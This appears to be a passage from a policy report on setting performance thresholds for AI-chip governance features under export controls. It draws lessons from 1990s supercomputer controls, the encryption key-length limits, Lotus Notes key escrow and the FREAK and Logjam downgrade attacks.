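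### Between what can be controlled and what dangerous uses need

Goodman and colleagues proposed a test for choosing a threshold. Export controls on computers make sense only if some important security problems need powerful computers, hostile countries could use such computers, and governments can control them. The third condition sets a lower bound, below which computers are too numerous, small and widely sold to control. The first two set an upper bound, which is the performance needed by the least demanding dangerous use above the lower bound. A workable threshold lies between the two bounds.

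In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research uses began at about 7,000, and another, which included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. The government's choice of 7,000 for civilian buyers was consistent with the test. But they expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would have put it above the starting levels of both groups.

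Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) found controls still viable but much weaker, because few uses clearly met all three conditions. GAO disputed part of the evidence. According to a summary of its September 1998 findings, countries of concern could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and US makers reported losing no sales of such machines to foreign competitors. The limited foreign supply suggests that the lower bound was less certain than it looked, though it doesn't show that governments could control US machines once those machines sold in large numbers.

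The test needs adapting for governance features. The lower bound becomes the performance that a buyer can easily get without the feature, from exempt gaming cards, used chips or foreign makers. The RTX 5090, at 6,704, is a reasonable marker. The upper bound is harder to define because a dangerous use needs a cluster, and the builder can make up for slower chips with larger numbers. It depends on how many chips someone could collect unnoticed:

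Highest useful line = total TPP the dangerous use needs ÷ number of uncovered chips a buyer could hide

Suppose a use needs 12 million TPP, the BIS threshold for rented computing. If a buyer could hide 1,000 chips, the cutoff could be no higher than 12,000, which is somewhat above the RTX 5090. If the buyer could hide 5,000, the cutoff could be no higher than 2,400, which gaming cards already exceed. A chip cutoff alone would then fail the test, and the government would need to find clusters by other means, such as power use or inspections.

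The gap between the two bounds can also close quickly. If better algorithms halve the 12 million every eight months while gaming cards improve by 28% a year, the bounds meet in about five months. If algorithms improve at the slow end of the estimated range, the bounds meet in about eight months.

### Does the danger stay put or move with the frontier?

People who disagree about whether the cutoff should rise often disagree about what makes an AI system dangerous. If the danger comes from a fixed level of capability, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a weapon, the cutoff should fall, because reaching that level takes less computing power every year. The cutoff can rise as the most capable systems improve if the danger comes mainly from those systems.

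Aarne and Petrie favour a cutoff that rises with the frontier. They accept that better algorithms will let people reach any given capability with less computing power. But the same advances usually make large training runs more productive too, so developers with the most compute should stay ahead. Those developers can use their stronger systems to build defences, which makes a model of any given capability less dangerous over time. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an international agreement probably needs to govern only the moving frontier, without maintaining a fixed limit forever.

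The first part of the argument is strong. The second assumes that the people with the best models build the defences, and that everyone else installs them before a weaker model does harm. A frontier model might find a flaw in hospital software within minutes, while thousands of hospitals take months to apply the fix. The delay could be longer for biological weapons, because a vaccine needs trials and factories even if a model designs it quickly. Aarne and Petrie say they can't rule out that small amounts of computing capacity will pose a significant threat. In that case they would rely on intelligence agencies and police, supported by AI.

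Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026. If the compute required halves every eight months, the same capability would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 2030, roughly half of what DeepSeek used for V3. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s could complete that training in about 27 days. If speed is proportional to TPP, a buyer restricted to chips just under a fixed line of 4,800 would need about 6,800 of them to finish in the same time, compared with about 92 if the line were set at 30% of the best chip's TPP.

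The efficiency estimate behind this is uncertain because it measures how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to how dangerous they are, and the trend since 2023 may be different. But the comparison between a fixed and a rising cutoff doesn't depend on the estimate, since better algorithms help someone hiding uncovered chips under either rule. On these numbers, they multiply the effective computing power of a given number of chips by about 2.8 a year. A rising cutoff also lets the uncovered chips themselves improve, which brings the combined factor to about 4.8.

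A falling cutoff would hold the risk steady in theory, but it would soon require governance features on phones. Even someone who believes the danger depends on absolute rather than relative computing power therefore has reason to settle for a fixed cutoff, although this only delays that problem. The choice also depends on the feature's purpose. The cutoff for usage reports can rise with the frontier if the reports are meant to show what frontier developers are training. Registration and location checks are meant to reveal who is accumulating chips, so raising their cutoff would hide increasingly capable clusters every year.

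### How the AI OVERWATCH Act would change its thresholds

The U.S. Senate text of April 2026 combines fixed thresholds with a slow procedure for changing them. Once 24 months have passed since Commerce sent Congress the required AI strategy, BIS could add or modify technical limits by publishing a notice, if it met these conditions:

- the change has no adverse effect on national security;
- at least 30 days beforehand, Commerce consults the responsible committees in both chambers and sends them an updated strategy;
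- the Operating Committee for Export Policy, a group of government agencies that handles disputed export decisions, approves the change by majority vote.

The same conditions apply to both of the bill's classes of chip, whether a threshold is being raised or lowered. In practice, the security condition makes lowering a threshold easier than raising one, because officials would find it hard to argue that a tighter limit on sales to China harms US security.

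If the bill became law at the end of 2026 and Commerce sent the strategy six months later, BIS could make its first change in mid-2029. By then, at the growth rate used above, the best chip would be about five times as fast as Rubin. After that, each change could take as little as 30 days once the agencies agreed. The 1997 law, by contrast, had no initial freeze but required a six-month wait for every increase in the notification level. Something closer to the 1997 arrangement would suit a feature rule better, because chipmakers need notice of each change and a new risk might require a change within the first two years.

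The bill also fixes the definitions of TPP and performance density as they stood in 3A090 on 1 January 2026. This stops BIS from loosening the law by redefining the measure, but the definitions could become outdated. The 1997 requirements had the same problem because they referred to MTOPS, and McLoughlin and Fergusson noted in 2006 that changing to a new measure might need approval from Congress. Under the bill, BIS could apparently add a new test once the freeze ended, but the existing tests would keep their 2026 definitions.

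The bill lowers the cutoff for new products. A data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 is banned at a TPP of 4,800 instead of 21,000, and a slower chip is banned if it reaches 3A090's lowest combined thresholds for TPP and density. The bill uses the same processing thresholds for its less restricted class. A new chip could therefore fall into that class without being banned only because of its memory or link speed, its existing export classification or its similarity to another product. As makers retire their older designs, almost nothing between 4,800 and 21,000 would remain eligible for a licence to China. The effective ceiling for sales would fall from 35% of the B300's TPP to 0.4% of the best chip's in 2030.

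That makes sense if the aim is to widen the US lead over China, because Chinese buyers could never move up to newer designs. The same approach could also be useful for governance features, which engineers can build into new chips far more easily than into old ones. For example, a rule could require a feature at 4,800 for chips first marketed after a certain date, but only at 21,000 for older models.

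The date would need a careful definition. The bill doesn't specify when a revised product counts as new. The later version of Nvidia's H20, for example, has more memory than the original but the same arithmetic speed. A maker could present a similar revision of an older, faster chip as the original product and keep the more lenient threshold. A feature rule could instead use the date on which the maker first produced the die, which would be harder to dispute.

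## What do the old key-length limits on encryption exports show?

From 1992 to 2000, the US government used key length to decide which encryption products companies could export easily. Its December 1996 rule is the closest precedent for a governance-feature cutoff, because it let companies sell stronger products abroad if they worked on a feature officials wanted. The government dropped that condition two years later. The rule failed partly because software is much harder to control than chips, but it also had problems that a chip cutoff could share.

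### What an extra bit does

An encryption program scrambles data with a secret key, a string of bits (ones and zeros). If the method has no shortcut, an outsider has to try one key after another until the data becomes readable. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long to find as a 40-bit key. On average, the search succeeds after trying half the possible keys. The table gives average search times at 88 billion keys per second, the speed of a record-breaking machine from 1998.

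| Key length | Possible keys | Average search time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 4.7 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁹ years |

Blaze, Diffie and colleagues noted in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996) that 128-bit encryption typically needs little more computing than 40-bit encryption. Companies therefore had only a legal reason, not a commercial one, to sell the weaker encryption.

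### From 40 bits to no limit

In the early 1990s the State Department controlled most encryption exports as munitions. A 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association moved some mass-market software to the Commerce Department's lighter controls. To qualify, a program had to use the RC2 cipher, the RC4 cipher or both, with 40-bit keys. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by an expert committee, found no specific analytical basis for choosing 40 bits and describes the choice as probably a political compromise.

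The State Department published the detailed conditions in a newsletter, so it could change them without asking for public comment. One condition set a 512-bit limit on the public keys that programs use to exchange secret keys. (These have to be much longer than secret keys because there are mathematical shortcuts for breaking them.) To check a product, the department sent its maker some test data and a random key, then compared the maker's encrypted result with the correct one. Products made only for banking could use keys of any length.

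On 30 December 1996 the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) took all non-military encryption off the munitions list. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), from the Bureau of Export Administration (renamed BIS in 2002), set the new export conditions. These favoured products with key recovery, which let officials with legal authority read a user's data without the user's cooperation or knowledge. A "key recovery agent", either an outside organisation or the exporter itself, would hold the keys or whatever else was needed to unlock the data.

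| Product | Condition for export under the December 1996 rule |
|---|---|
| Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | One review, in as little as seven days |
| Up to 56 bits, without key recovery | One review and an approved plan to build or market products with key recovery; renewal every six months, until the end of 1998 |
| With key recovery | One review and an acceptable key recovery agent |
| Most other products | A licence, decided case by case |

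This was a stepped scheme, and a company had to make a promise to qualify for the 56-bit step. The Bureau judged the company's plan by factors such as the scale of its research, its marketing and how soon it would name an agent. Few agents existed, so the Bureau would consider some key-recovery products before they had one, if the exporter named an agent by the end of 1998.

The exporter could sell 56-bit products as soon as the Bureau approved its plan, even if it added the feature later or never. The Bureau could refuse to renew the permission, but it couldn't recall products already sold, and the rule let exporters keep supporting them after the two years ended. A government that relaxes chip controls in return for a governance feature could avoid this weakness by requiring the feature to work before the first shipment.

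The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), a rule published that September, allowed exports of any key length to banks and other financial institutions in specified countries. A second rule with the same title, published on 31 December, dropped the key-recovery plans and six-month renewals for 56-bit products and allowed any key length for insurers, health organisations and online merchants in listed countries. These exemptions required exporters to know what their customers were doing. For example, a merchant could use a product to take orders and payments but not for general messaging.

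The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) replaced the list of sectors in January 2000. After a technical review, companies could export products of any key length to any non-government user outside a few embargoed countries. They could also export retail products to foreign governments, but still needed a licence to export other products to them. Programmers who published source code freely on the internet only had to tell the Bureau where it was.

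### How computers overtook the limits

| Date | Key length | Who searched, and with what | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | Damien Doligez in France, with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | An MIT undergraduate, with one $83,000 graphics computer | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student, with about 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
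| Early 1998 | 56 bits | Volunteers, with tens of thousands of computers | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, with a purpose-built machine | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | The same machine and a volunteer network | About 22 hours |

The 40-bit limit lasted three years before someone publicly found a key. The 56-bit limit lasted less than six months before another group of volunteers found a key in June 1997. According to O'Reilly, a technical publisher, these efforts involved up to 22,000 people and more than 50,000 processors.

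The 1998 machine was more alarming than the network, because nobody could assemble a network of that size in secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil liberties group, built the machine in under a year for less than $250,000 to rebut official claims that breaking one message would take multimillion-dollar networks months. EFF was somewhat lucky to find the key after searching only about a quarter of the possibilities. But a second machine would have been cheaper, since most of the money went on one-time research and design, according to Rambus, which later bought one of the firms that designed the first.

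The machine undermined a two-year-old forecast. In 1996 the National Research Council had recommended making products with DES, the standard 56-bit cipher, easy to export, and expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade. The council assumed that only the most motivated and best-funded organisations could search for a 56-bit key in that time. It also advised the government to raise the limit periodically, but a review every few years could easily have missed a change this fast.

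Blaze and colleagues had been more cautious. They calculated in January 1996 that a $400 card with a programmable chip could find a 40-bit key in about five hours, at eight cents per key. For a 56-bit key, they estimated that $300,000 of custom chips would need three hours. EFF's machine would have taken over a hundred hours on average, so they had underestimated DES's strength, but they were right that a modest organisation could break it.

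Blaze and colleagues also showed how to allow for future hardware. They estimated that protection against the best-funded attackers of 1996 required 75-bit keys, and assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months. Each doubling requires a key one bit longer, so data that must stay secret for 20 years needs about 14 more bits, or 89 in total. They recommended at least 90.

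The same arithmetic shows that indexing a cutoff to hardware can't correct a badly chosen starting point. If the government had indexed the 40-bit limit from 1992, the limit would have risen by about five bits by 2000. A 45-bit key would then have been as hard to break as a 40-bit key was in 1992, but that was still too weak for most businesses.

### Separate editions and shared keys

Some companies responded by offering two editions. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and Canada, and offered a 40-bit version for download. The download was far more convenient, so more Americans used the weak version than the strong one. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which US customers could replace, though the National Research Council expected many would not.

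The committee found that developing a second edition was relatively cheap. Marketing, manufacturing and supporting two editions cost much more, especially for products that ran on many kinds of computer. Because about half of US information technology companies' sales were abroad, many settled for a single edition that they could export. US law placed no limit on encryption at home, but the export limit still weakened the encryption Americans could easily buy.

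Uncertainty about licences could also lead companies to remove features that the rules allowed. One company told the committee that it had removed all encryption from a product because of the export rules, including exempt functions for checking users' identities. The committee recognised that clearer rules have a drawback too, because companies tend to go "right up to the line", as Nvidia later did with the H20.

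Lotus, a software company owned by IBM, found a third way to comply. The international edition of its Notes program used 64-bit keys but gave the US government 24 of the bits. In Kaufman (1996), in *Re: Lotus Notes*, a company document describes the method:

1. The program picks a random 64-bit key for the data.
2. It encrypts 24 bits of that key with a public key supplied by the US government, and attaches the result to the data.
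3. The government uses its matching private key to read those 24 bits, then searches for the other 40.
4. Anyone else has to search for all 64 bits, which takes about 17 million times as long.

To stop users from deleting the attached field, the receiving copy of Notes reconstructed it and refused to decrypt the data if the result did not match the field it had received. Evading the check therefore required modifying the program at both ends. Kaufman acknowledged that software alone could not prevent tampering entirely. Ray Ozzie, who developed Notes, called the arrangement a short-term solution and said the company had been "desperate enough" to negotiate it, according to The Wall Street Journal's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996).

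Lotus had published the scheme, but some customers apparently didn't understand it. In November 1997 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* caused a scandal in Sweden by reporting that the country's parliament and tax agency used the international edition.

### The argument over lost sales

The National Research Council could not estimate the affected market to within a factor of 100. Its figures ranged from several hundred million dollars a year, counting products sold only for security, to many tens of billions, counting every product that might contain encryption. Foreign customers seldom explained why they had chosen another supplier, and some never asked US companies for a bid. It was also unclear how much of a lost sale to count when encryption was a small part of a large program. The Commerce Department would face some of the same problems if the Chip Security Act required it to assess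 foreign competition each year.

Foreign alternatives existed. Trusted Information Systems, a US security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. But many were separate programs that only encrypted files, and the brochures and manuals the committee examined revealed serious flaws. One British product accepted a one-character password. Few foreign companies offered encryption inside general business software, so the committee concluded that US controls had slowed its spread. It warned that this advantage might not last, because foreign companies had the skills to build such products.

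The committee wanted the government to relax the controls gradually without abolishing them. It also cautioned that ending them would not ensure foreign markets for US products. The 1996 rule, by contrast, excluded encryption from the usual legal procedures on foreign availability. The President had determined that exports could harm national security even if similar products were available abroad, and that the relevant facts were too sensitive to disclose or submit to a court for review.

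### Export modes that lasted until 2015

The limits did their most lasting damage after the government lifted them. When a browser connects securely to a website, the two first agree on an encryption method. To work with exported browsers, websites in the 1990s supported "export" modes with 40-bit encryption and 512-bit keys for the key exchange. Many kept those modes after January 2000 because removing them took effort and nobody seemed to be using them.

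In March 2015, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, in which an attacker between the browser and the website altered the browser's opening message to request an export mode. A bug in several major browsers then made them accept the website's 512-bit key, although they had never asked for it. Researchers broke such a key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing. More than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates still accepted the export mode.

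Logjam, which researchers disclosed in May 2015, attacked Diffie–Hellman, another way of agreeing on keys. It exploited a weakness in the protocol itself, not a bug in particular browsers. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of computation on that prime, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

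### How far the comparison with chips holds

The biggest difference between encryption software and AI chips is that software is easy to copy. The National Research Council pointed out that one program taken abroad could be copied perfectly without limit, and that experts could carry the methods across a border in their heads. A smuggled H200 can't be duplicated like a program, and only a few factories can make an equivalent chip. The council's committee thought that export controls had worked reasonably well for encryption hardware and that software was the harder problem. The failure of the key-length limits is therefore weak evidence that a chip cutoff would fail.

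However, the software in a governance feature can be as easy to copy as an encryption program. If someone finds a way to fake a location reply or remove a firmware speed limit, others can use it with almost no effort. Protecting the chip's secret key in hardware would make this more difficult, but as the Notes scheme illustrates, a check done entirely in software can make cheating harder but can't prevent it.

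Combining weak products was a concern in the 1990s too. The 1992 conditions prohibited a program from passing the same data through both approved ciphers, because doing so might have made the data harder to read. A software company could enforce that rule inside its own program, but a chipmaker can't enforce a similar one on chips that a customer connects, which is the reason for the cluster cutoffs described earlier.

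Separate domestic and export editions could also return, because the Chip Security Act exempts domestic sales and a maker could build the feature into export models alone. The history of encryption suggests that many makers would prefer to sell one version everywhere, especially because a second chip design costs far more than a second software edition. A single version would do less harm at home than it did in the 1990s, since an unused location check would cost an American buyer a few dollars, while the exportable Netscape browser left its American users with weak security.

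Both kinds of cutoff also become outdated, but raising them late does different harm. The key-length limits became too low because attackers' computers improved and ordinary users needed more protection, so a late increase left people's data exposed. Raising a chip cutoff late mostly adds costs and paperwork, as with the old supercomputer limits.

Distrust of government access could also recur. The comparison with Notes, like the one with the Clipper chip, fits operating licences better than location checks. Both the Notes scheme and a licence system depend on one very valuable secret. A thief who stole the government's private key for Notes could have reduced every international user's protection to 40 bits, and one who stole the key that signs operating licences could keep any number of smuggled chips running.

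The 1996 rule also tied its concession to a system that nobody had built, and the government dropped the condition before the system existed. A chip rule that relied on tamper-resistant enclosures today would have the same problem. The lighter duties lasted longer, with technical reviews and some reporting continuing after January 2000. Companies probably found these duties easier to accept because they didn't require a third party to hold customers' keys.

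The FREAK and Logjam attacks suggest that old versions of a governance feature need to be retired carefully. A location server might have to accept an old, weak signature method because early chips can't use a newer one. If newer chips also support the old method, an attacker could make them use it and forge their replies. Regulators could require makers to remove the old method from newer chips and set a date after which servers would reject it. Owners of the early chips would then need another way to comply, such as an inspection.
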